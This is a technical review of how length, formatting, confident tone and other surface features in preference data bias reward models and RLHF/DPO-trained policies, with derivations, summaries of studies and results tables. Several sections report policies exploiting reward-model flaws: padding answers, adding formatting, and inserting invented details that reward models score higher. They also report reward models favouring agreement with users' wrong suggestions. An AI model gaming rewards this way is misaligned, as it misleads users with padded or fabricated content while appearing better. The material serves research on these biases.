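# Length and other spurious features in preference data, and their effect on measured model values

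## Preference training, surface features and measured values

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers show a judge, either a person or a second language model used in place of a person, two answers to the same prompt and record which one the judge picks. They then adjust the model to write more answers like the picked ones. The method suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer, such as advice, fiction and moral questions.

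A judge's choice between answers depends on their content and partly on surface features, which are aspects of how an answer is written, such as length, lists, bold text and a confident tone. Length bias is the tendency for longer answers to get higher scores or win rates than their content justifies. A model trained on biased choices can learn to write longer answers. Researchers also treat trained models' answers to moral questions as evidence of the models' values. Because the same training shapes these answers, some of what looks like a moral outlook could be a habit of style.

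### From one comparison to a trained model

Few developers publish how they collect comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent public sets of human comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how a comparison is made. Two different models from a pool of 17 each answer a real user's prompt, taken from a public archive of chatbot conversations. Three to five annotators independently rate the two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and each justifies the choice in a sentence or two.

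If four annotators give scores of 2, 2, 1 and −1, the team keeps the three that agree most, averages them to 1.67 and rounds to 2, so the second answer is recorded as the preferred one. If those three scores had been more than two points apart, the team would have discarded the comparison. Comparisons that round to zero stay in the published set of about 40,000 but are not used to train reward models.

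A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one of them marked as preferred. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce even a finely graded scale to this binary mark, and that the preferred answer need only be better than the other. Both answers may be wrong, and the mark does not record the annotators' reasons for preferring one. If the preferred answer was both clearer and a hundred words longer, the mark does not show whether they chose it for its clarity or its length.

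To learn from such marks, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for paired comparisons, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state for language models. Give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

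Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. The probability for the higher-scoring answer is 73% with a lead of 1 point, 88% with a lead of 2, and 95% with a lead of 3. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt changes no prediction. The pairs therefore don't determine how scores compare across prompts. If an answer about tax scores 4 and an answer about euthanasia scores 2, the scores don't show which answer is better.

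A reward model is a language model that developers have refitted to output a single score. They train it by minimising, over all preference pairs, the average of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

When the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the training loss for the pair is 0.31; when it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. A model can therefore lower its loss by using any property of the text that helps distinguish chosen from rejected answers, whatever the annotators had in mind. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) note in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that a model can learn the features they catalogue even if those features don't cause people's choices. How much weight training gives such a feature is a question for the theory of preference learning.

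In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the policy, the language model that will talk to users, to produce high-scoring answers. The policy starts as a copy of a reference model, usually one that has already learned to follow instructions. Training maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference).

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own answers. It grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, and β sets how strongly the drift is penalized. The penalty is useful because a reward model's scores are accurate only for answers like those in its training data, and because a policy trained without it can collapse into a few high-scoring replies.

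This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over β, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives the short one 80% of the time and the long one 20%, and the reward model scores the long one a point higher. The long answer's share rises to 40% at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. Training only approximates this solution, but the exponential explains why small scoring errors matter. If half a point of the long answer's lead comes only from its length, that half point multiplies its odds by about 148 at β = 0.1.

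Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Put into the Bradley-Terry rule, that leaves a cost that developers can compute from the policy itself:

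−log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

Minimising the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. The policy picks up surface features of the pairs this way, just as it does when trained with a reward model.

Best-of-n draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Because it needs no training of the policy, it is an easy way to find out what a reward model would push a policy toward. A common formula puts the divergence from the reference model at log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives worked examples in which the exact divergence levels off while the formula's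 value keeps rising, so the formula is better treated as an upper limit.

### What makes a feature spurious

Many features, including accuracy, predict which answer wins. Identifying the spurious ones requires a real or imagined intervention that changes the feature while holding the content fixed. If the quality of the answer stays the same, the feature is spurious. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) illustrates the same test with pictures. If most photographs of dogs show grass, grass predicts the label "dog", but adding grass to a picture without a dog does not make the label true, whereas adding a dog's face does.

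Writers on preference training disagree about what must stay the same when an intervention changes a spurious feature. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, assume that human preferences stay the same. But their own examples of how spurious features arise include annotators who prefer longer or more formal answers even when the content is equally good, and those annotators' preferences would change. Quality is the safer criterion, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses it. The paper holds that length and style have no causal influence on an answer's true reward, so a sound reward model's score should not depend on them.

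Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a definition that requires no intervention. Given a fixed list of features, they call one spurious if average true reward does not vary with it among answers to the same prompt that match on all the others. This suits statistical work, but whether a feature counts as spurious depends on what else is on the list. Both definitions are hard to apply because nobody observes true reward directly. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the counterfactual definition requires a person to read the altered examples, which is expensive.

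### Two sources of the correlation

Length can predict the preference label because annotators favour longer answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people each rated up to four answers to the same opening prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. Of twelve textual features, length had the strongest association with the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher, after adjustment for the other features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. Lists and headings were associated with an increase of 1.93 points. The participants had filled in a survey on what they wanted from an AI system, and none of its questions concerned length or formatting. Movva and colleagues studied a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. With length held constant,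 headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher.

These are associations, and longer answers may simply have had more in them. Settling that takes experiments that vary length and information separately.

The correlation can also arise with no annotator in the picture. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied a shortcut in which developers take one large and one small model and mark the large model's answer as chosen every time. For any yes-or-no feature, such as the presence of a bulleted list, they prove that someone who looks at that feature alone can guess the label with accuracy

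½ + ½ · |p − q|,

where p and q are the rates at which the two models' answers show the feature. If the large model uses bullets in 70% of its answers and the small one in 30%, bullets alone give the right label 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models leaves that figure where it is. In one test, training a small open model on such pairs moved its average benchmark score by −0.14 points, against a gain of 4.80 from the original dataset, which drew on many models and a language-model judge. Drawing on more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained.

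Mixing many models averages out individual quirks of style, but it cannot remove a correlation that holds across models in general. Curci and colleagues suggest one such correlation, that stronger models may happen to write longer answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a recent open model, reports that the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one in a significant portion of the unfiltered preference data. Those labels came partly from a judge and partly from the large-model shortcut, so both sources may have contributed. Evaluation sets also contain spurious features. Wang and colleagues point out that in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the preferred solutions to mathematics problems put the final answer in a box, while the rejected ones put it after a heading.

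The two sources of the correlation between length and preference need different remedies. When annotators favour length, some of the labels are wrong, and better instructions or a second opinion could correct them. More careful annotation would not remove the correlation that arises because good answers happen to be long, since every label can be right in that case.

### Three test cases

A reply to someone asking how long to boil an egg might restate the question, give the time, and then repeat the time in other words. Cutting the repetition would shorten the reply without changing its content or making it less useful. Length is a spurious feature here, so if a reward model scores the padded version higher, that score is wrong.

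If two answers explain how to replace a light switch, and only the longer one tells the reader to check that the power is off, the longer answer is better because of that check, not because of its length. It would still be better if it were cut to the length of the shorter answer with the check kept, or if the shorter answer were padded to match it. Length is therefore spurious by the interventional definition even in this pair, although a reward model that counted words would have ranked the pair correctly. Lamparth and colleagues instead argue that length contributes directly to quality through comprehensiveness, and their definition will usually class it as relevant. The definitions disagree because they hold different things fixed. If all the content is fixed, comprehensiveness is fixed too and length adds nothing, but if only a list of features is fixed and comprehensiveness isn't on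 it, length acts as a proxy for comprehensiveness.

The definition is harder to apply to moral questions. For example, someone might ask whether to tell a sister that her husband is having an affair. One answer is yes, because she has a right to know. A longer answer gives the case for and against telling her, then also concludes yes. Length by itself is still spurious, since a good editor could fit both sides into two sentences. Whether balance is spurious depends on what counts as a good moral answer. A reader who thinks moral advice must address the opposing case will find the answer worse without it, while a reader who wanted a straight reply will call it hedging. Removing the opposing case also changes the position that the answer states, because a yes given after real hesitation is weaker.

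Annotators disagree about whether definitive answers are better. Movva and colleagues found that asserting a definitive opinion lowered an answer's win rate by 8 points in the dataset that Chen and colleagues used, whereas a definitive, unqualified answer gained 8 points on Reddit. Length and balance are also hard to separate in the ratings. Chen and colleagues report that people perceived longer answers as covering more viewpoints, and that the reward for length was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics.

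### Measured values

A stated moral position is the verdict, rating or argument that a model gives in reply to a moral question. Measured values are the values that researchers attribute to a model on the strength of such positions, or of a reward model's scores. The term leaves open whether the model has values in any deeper sense. Researchers draw the positions out in four main ways, here called elicitation formats:

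- Forced choice. The model reads a scenario and must reply 0 for "inappropriate" or 1 for "appropriate", as in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026).
- Rating scale. The model rates how wrong it is for a girl to laugh at a student who forgets her lines in a school play, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), an item that *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) takes from an existing survey of human moral judgment.
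- Open answer. The model replies freely to a forum post whose writer asks who was in the wrong, and a second model judges whether the reply sides with the writer; Lamparth and colleagues analyse replies of this kind.
- Score comparison. A reward model scores two ready-made answers, one defending a lie that spares a friend's feelings and one condemning it, and the researcher takes the higher score as the reward model's position.

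The response format affects the result. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which of two values they put first. Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the replies were neutral, and a forced choice would have recorded each of these as a preference for one value. Studies disagree about the direction in which a forced choice shifts the measured values. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which multiple-choice replies became closer to random once the researchers corrected for the order and labelling of the options, another in which cultural effects grew stronger without fixed options, and a third that found multiple-choice and open answers fairly consistent.

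The formats also differ in how much their surface features can vary. A single digit has virtually no length or layout, while an open answer has both. A score comparison depends entirely on two written texts, each with a length and tone set by its writer.

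## Length and style biases in reward models and trained models

Language models tend to write longer answers after RLHF. Researchers noticed this early but mostly dismissed it as a quirk of the reinforcement learning algorithm, until *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from length.

The study used three sets of preference pairs, each labeled in a different way. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to open questions, with the preferred answer chosen by people. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies written by a language model, where the rejected reply is the one the model was instructed to make unhelpful. For each set, the team trained a reward model and then a policy, both starting from a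 language model with 7 billion parameters. During policy training, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

These reward models gave longer answers higher scores, so a policy could have raised its reward just by writing more. To test this, the team grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared average reward before and after training within each band. A gain within a band can't come from length. On WebGPT, the total gain was 0.82 points and the gain within bands was 0.02, or 2% of the total. Gains within bands made up 27% of the total on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The move to longer answers thus accounts for about 98% of the improvement in reward on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack.

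The WebGPT figure is unreliable because answers from before and after training overlapped so little in length that few length bands allowed a comparison. With a stronger KL penalty, the share within bands rose to 15%. The Stack result may look better than it should, because the reference model's answers there were already close to the maximum length and could not get much longer.

### A reward made of length alone

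Singhal and colleagues then threw the reward model away and trained policies on

R(y) = 1 − |length(y) / L − 1|,

where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 120, an answer of 60 tokens scores 0.5, and so does one of 180. Language models acting as judges compared each policy's answers with the reference model's on 500 new prompts. As a control, the team also drew eight answers from the reference model and kept the longest. The table gives win rates against the reference model, with average length in tokens in brackets.

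| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The last row suggests that this wasn't only because the judges liked long answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-trained policy's answer but won only about half the time, so the policy must have changed in some other way too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and other degenerate text, so the policy made its answers longer by making them more descriptive. If so, rewarding length also led the policy to add some content.

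The result reflects worse on the reward models. WebGPT's reward model was trained on thousands of human comparisons, yet by this measure it did little better than a word count. The measure is weak, though, because judges that overlooked other improvements would have produced the same tie.

The reward models' scores depended on length more strongly than the preference data alone would suggest. Always picking the longer answer gives the right label for 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. But when each reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. During training, the models' confidence stayed low on most pairs. Where it became high, they had usually scored the longer answer higher, and most of their high-confidence errors also favored the longer answer.

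The team also discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT this removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so most of its accuracy above chance had come from length. On Stack accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the reference model and beat the ordinary RLHF policy 57% of the time. On RLCD the correlation barely changed, remaining at 0.62.

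Shen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023). They describe reward models as taking a shortcut by treating longer responses as preferred, and report that the longer outputs did not contain correspondingly more helpful information. To correct this, they trained a second component to capture the length signal.

### How a small skew in the data grows

DPO leads to the same growth in length, even though it has no separate reward model that could cause it. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two standard sets of human comparisons. Preferred answers are on average 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data and 8% longer in a set of summaries of Reddit posts. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long, well outside the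 usual range in the data.

Lower values of β gave longer answers, as the exponential solution for the optimal policy would suggest, but length did not depend only on drift from the reference model. When Park and colleagues added a term to the loss that offsets length, low-β policies produced answers no longer than those of ordinary high-β policies, and GPT-4 chose them more often, by close to 20% on the dialogue data. Most of the extra length therefore did not improve the answers, at least as judged by GPT-4, which is known to favor long answers.

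Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how several features of model outputs changed during RLHF. The models' summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its source also doubled, although the data favored copying only slightly.

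In the dialogue data, about 8% of preferred answers and about 8% of rejected answers were lists, so counting lists would not have revealed a problem. After RLHF, about half of the policy's answers were lists. A feature can evidently gain weight in a reward model without any visible skew in the labels, which limits what an audit of the preference data can rule out.

The direction of the length bias depends on the reward. For a third task, Eisenstein and colleagues used a reward model that judges whether a summary is consistent with its source. Under that reward, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A short, vague summary has fewer details that the reward model can mark as wrong.

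The same drift appeared with reward models trained from different random starting points, and with the average of five such models. Averaging had helped with errors specific to one reward model, but all five shared this one. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy's answers so far from the preference data that every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

### Length as part of quality

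All of these studies face the objection that longer answers are often better, so a reward model that scores them higher may be scoring quality accurately.

Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split a language model judge's preference into two parts. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic content. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to rise with length. In their account, length affects the judge's preference through information mass.

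To compare models fairly, an evaluator can keep reference answers of several lengths and compare each new answer with a reference from the same length interval. The evaluator might compare a 150-word answer with a reference of between 100 and 200 words, and a 500-word answer with a reference from a higher interval. A model then can't improve its win rate merely by writing more than the reference.

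If this account is right, much of what looks like length bias is a preference for information, which is not a spurious feature. A judge might still reward padding, which adds words without information, or information that is false or useless to the reader. Length matching also has a drawback, because it removes credit that an answer earned by covering a necessary point. It measures how well a model uses a given number of words, but not whether the model chose a sensible number.

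Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, add that annotators want long answers to some prompts and not to others. A reward model that favors long answers everywhere will therefore misscore answers to prompts that call for short ones. A uniform length penalty creates errors on the other prompts, and Bu and colleagues found that existing corrections often overshoot in this way. A reward model is therefore length-biased on a prompt only if it gives length more credit than it deserves there. Annotators' preferences are only a rough guide to how much credit length deserves, since annotators may themselves mistake length for effort.

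Singhal and colleagues' 98% is an upper bound on the length bias in that experiment, because their method attributes to length the effects of anything that accompanied it, including information.

### Length in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested reward models for length bias with grade-school mathematics problems, whose solutions can be padded without changing the answer. A language model wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. It then rewrote the correct solutions with more explanation and context, which raised their average to 477 words. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one just as often when the correct one is padded.

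The team tested five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and a fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is a 2023 model built on the older DeBERTa architecture. It is weak by current standards, with 26% accuracy on RewardBench 2 compared with 70% to 89% for the others. The table gives the main results, including some for biases other than length. "Hedging loss" is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer opens with an expression of doubt. "Yields to user" is how often the reward model drops a correct answer after the user suggests a wrong one. The last column gives the average correlation between score and length among 64 answers to the same prompt.

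| Reward model | Correct solution chosen, short | Correct solution chosen, padded | Hedging loss | Yields to user | Length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% | +0.17 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% | +0.09 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% | +0.07 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% | −0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% | +0.13 |

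DeBERTa shows the familiar bias toward longer answers. It can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they are of similar length, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when padding has made it much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias, losing between 7 and 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution is padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think the curation went too far. It is reasonable to mark down a 477-word solution to a child's arithmetic problem, but not to rank it below a wrong one. The test assumes that the rewriting introduced no mistakes.

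The correlations in the last column come from general instructions and are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and different models to write the answers. On mathematics problems, the four newer models had correlations between −0.02 and +0.03. Fein and colleagues also report correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 for these models across all the answers in RewardBench 2, but those figures measure something different because they mix answers to different prompts.

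One should not conclude that current reward models dislike elaborate answers. RM-Bench, another test, pairs right answers with subtly wrong ones and varies the style of both. In its easy setting the right answer has the more elaborate style, with more detail and formatting. In the normal setting the styles match, and in the hard setting the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) collects scores for the Skywork models:

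| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2, Gemma 27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The older 27-billion-parameter model is less accurate than random guessing when style favours the wrong answer. The bias is much smaller in the newer series and smallest in the model trained on the most data, but every model in the table still loses accuracy in the hard setting.

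The Qwen 8B model loses 14 points when Fein and colleagues pad the right answer, and 22 points on RM-Bench when the wrong answer, rather than the right one, has the more elaborate style. The most likely explanation is that the two tests lengthen answers with different material. Repetitive explanation of simple sums lowers the score, while detail and headings raise it. "Length bias" is then a poor name for what remains in these models, since added length can raise or lower the score depending on what the added text contains.

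### Confidence, agreement, answer order and model style

Fein and colleagues found larger effects for confident tone. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to questions from four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. A sound reward model would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer. Adding the phrase alone cut accuracy by 23 points on average across the five models. When both answers were wrong, the Skywork Llama model scored the hedged one higher only 0.7% of the time on the mathematics questions and at most 10% of the time on the other benchmarks.

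On questions that the Skywork Llama model got wrong, it scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Its preference for confidence is therefore not limited to answers it can identify as correct, where the preference might be reasonable. The bias is not universal. On one benchmark of plausible wrong answers, the Allen Institute's model scored hedged wrong answers above direct ones 63% of the time.

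In a related test, the team appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would favour high confidence on the questions it gets right and low confidence on the others. The correlation between the favoured label and the reward model's correctness was 0.35 for the best model, the Skywork Llama, and close to zero for DeBERTa.

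Agreement with the user corrupts scores much as surface features do, although it concerns what an answer claims. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a line in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The reward model then gave its highest score to a wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The rate also varied by subject. For the Skywork Llama model, it was 51% on mathematics and 12% on the benchmark of plausible wrong answers.

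The order of answer options also affected accuracy. The team listed the options in the question and varied the position of the correct one. For the Skywork Llama model, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions A to D was 7.6 points on mathematics and 0.8 points on a broad test of academic subjects. When the options appeared in running text, its accuracy on mathematics differed by 24 points between the first and last positions. DeBERTa tended to favour the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first.

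The last of the five measurements concerns the style of particular language models. The team took 4,800 answers written by 24 models and had ten other models, or other versions, calculate how probable each answer was. An answer that is much more probable under one model than under the rest is, roughly, in that model's style. The team then correlated this relative probability with the reward. The correlations were weak on average, with mean absolute values between 0.08 and 0.12, or about 1% of the variance in the ranking of scores, but they were stronger for some styles. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers in the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, and the Skywork Llama model gave lower scores to answers in the style of the older Llama 2 models, with correlations of about −0.2.

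This last result is the hardest to interpret because the comparison did not hold answer quality fixed, and text typical of a newer model may be better than text typical of Llama 2. The tests of padding, hedging and order are stronger evidence because they change one thing at a time. Fein and colleagues also reduced those biases by removing a direction from the reward model's internal activations. This correction worked poorly for agreement, and they judge it unsuited to model style.

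### Formatting

Layout is easier to vary than length, because bold type and bullets can be added or removed while the words stay almost the same. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models add or remove single features in answers to 512 varied prompts, and recorded how the score of the Skywork Llama model changed. Of seven features, only bold type clearly raised the score, by 0.39 points. Lists made no difference on average. Links lowered the score by 0.84 points, exclamations by 1.02 and emojis by 2.20.

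The effect varies by prompt, which the averages don't show. When the user asked for a how-to guide to an everyday task, turning the answer into a list added 2.30 points, which gives it a 91% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry rule. Lists suit instructions, so some of this preference may be the kind of sound judgment Bu and colleagues have in mind. A test on mixed prompts can still miss a strong preference that applies to one kind of request.

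Earlier experiments on format bias, which Wang and colleagues repeated to check their method, had found that a different reward model similarly favored bold type and penalized emojis. In those experiments, adding biased examples that made up less than 1% of the training data was enough to implant a significant preference for a format. That would be fewer than 400 pairs in a dataset of 40,000. Best-of-n and a form of DPO that collects new pairs during training both exploited the implanted bias, because a policy can change an answer's format more easily than it can improve the answer.

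### Searching for unknown biases

All of the tests so far started from a bias that somebody had already thought of. Wang and colleagues built an automated search that needs no such list and ran it on the Skywork Llama model, using only its inputs and scores. For an attribute A, such as "contains a quotation", they define

R(A) = average of r(x, answer with A) − r(x, answer without A),

and J(A) as the share of the same pairs in which a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the version with A. An attribute is a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below one half, meaning that the reward model likes it and the judge doesn't.

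The search runs in rounds. A language model reads sample answers with their scores and proposes attributes that might explain the high scores. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each attribute, and the reward model and the judge assess the rewrites. The most promising attributes and variations on them go on to the next round. At the end, three rewriting models from different companies repeat the edits, so that one model's habits can't account for the effect.

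The strangest result came from questions about politics. One sampled answer contained a typing error, and the search proposed spelling mistakes as an attribute. These lowered the score by 0.40 points. Of the variations that followed, doubled words lowered it by 0.76, extra spacing between words raised it by 0.91, and exactly three spaces between words raised it by 0.41, although the judge chose the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The effect appeared in most, but not all, conversational topics that called for plain text. Theories based on information mass or annotators' taste do not explain it.

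The search's second and more important finding was that the reward model favoured a brief, unsourced quotation from a named official in answers to questions about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader pattern and tested it by adding specific invented details to the answers. The score rose by 2.52 points on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred, while the judge chose the version with invented details in only 16% of cases. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the invented details increase information mass but reduce desirability, and the reward model gives a higher score for the added information.

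The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases in seven of them. Ten held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. Several are not surface features. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that describe the mistakes that get people caught, but also to answers with a short checklist for reporting the behaviour to the police.

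Whether some of the ten count as biases depends heavily on the choice of judge. One is a suggestion that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory might speak to a mental health professional, which many people would consider good advice. Triple spacing and invented details can be recognized as flaws without relying on Claude's judgment. But the study used synthetic prompts and a single reward model, so it doesn't show how common these two biases are elsewhere.

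Other audits suggest that style biases are widespread but uneven. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applied a different automated method to 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model based on Mistral 7B, and identified six features that a policy could exploit, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered prompts and answers in ten ways and found that stylistic changes to the answers did more damage, more often, than changes to the prompts. On chat prompts, six of the ten alterations had a significant effect on the Skywork V2 Llama model and none did on the older Gemma 27B model. Yet the Gemma model is the one that scores below chance on the hard setting of RM-Bench, so a model can pass one test of style and fail another.

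Leaderboards are a poor safeguard because their data contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for features that separate preferred from rejected answers. In the part that tests whether an answer stays on the question, nine of the ten strongest signs of a rejected answer were features such as length and formatting rather than particular words. In the mathematics part, an instructional opening predicted the preferred answer, and in the factual part, headings predicted the label. A reward model can get some of its accuracy there from layout.

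A bias in a reward model reaches the policy only if the policy sometimes writes the kind of text that the reward model overrates, as Wang and colleagues point out about their own findings. A policy that almost never puts three spaces between words will almost never be rewarded for it. But if 8% of a model's answers are lists, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue data, then 16 draws will include at least one list 74% of the time, and best-of-16 can pick it. Any language model can also easily produce invented details.

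## How preference training puts weight on a surface feature

In Park and colleagues' experiment, a slight skew in preference pairs became a large change in length. For this to happen, training must first put some weight on length, and optimisation must then turn that weight into longer answers. Moya and colleagues derive a formula for the first step and conclude from it that spurious features get weight even when every label is correct and the data are unlimited. The formula is sound, but the conclusion holds only under conditions that its usual statement leaves out.

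### Preference training as regression

Let φ(x, y) be a list of numbers that describes answer y to prompt x. Moya and colleagues allow any number of features and divide them into causal ones, which determine how good the answer is, and spurious ones. Two are enough here: quality, marked c, and length, marked s. They study a log-linear policy, which has the form

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y)) / Z(x).

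Here θ = (θ_c, θ_s) holds the weights that training adds to the reference model, and θ · φ is θ_c times quality plus θ_s times length. For a preference pair, let Δφ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The normalising term Z(x) cancels as before, and the DPO loss for the pair becomes

−log σ(β θ · Δφ).

This is logistic regression, the standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. The inputs are the differences in features between the two answers, and the outcome is which answer won. A reward model that is linear in the features has the same loss with β = 1, so the result applies to RLHF too.

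Each pair pushes θ in the direction of Δφ. The strength of the push is proportional to 1 − σ(β θ · Δφ), the probability that the current model gives to the wrong answer. At the optimum the pushes average to zero:

average of (1 − σ(β θ · Δφ)) Δφ = 0.

This equation generally has no exact solution in closed form. Near zero, however, σ(z) is close to ½ + z/4, with an error below 0.02 for z between −1 and 1. Moya and colleagues assume that β θ · Δφ stays small, which they call the local regime. Substituting the approximation gives

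½ μ − (β/4) Σθ = 0, and therefore Σθ = 2μ/β.

The vector μ = (μ_c, μ_s) is the average of Δφ, or how far chosen answers lead rejected ones in quality and in length. The matrix Σ holds average products of the differences: Σ_cc is the average squared difference in quality, Σ_ss the average squared difference in length, and Σ_cs the average of the two differences multiplied together. Σ_cs is positive when the longer answer in a pair tends to be the better one. Solving for the weight on length gives

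θ_s = (2/β) · (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²).

Moya and colleagues call the μ_s term mean bias. It is positive when chosen answers are longer on average. They call the Σ_cs term correlation leakage and describe it as weight meant for quality that leaks into length. That description is misleading in the most common case, where longer answers tend to be better. The leakage term is then negative, and it removes the part of the chosen answers' extra length that quality already explains.

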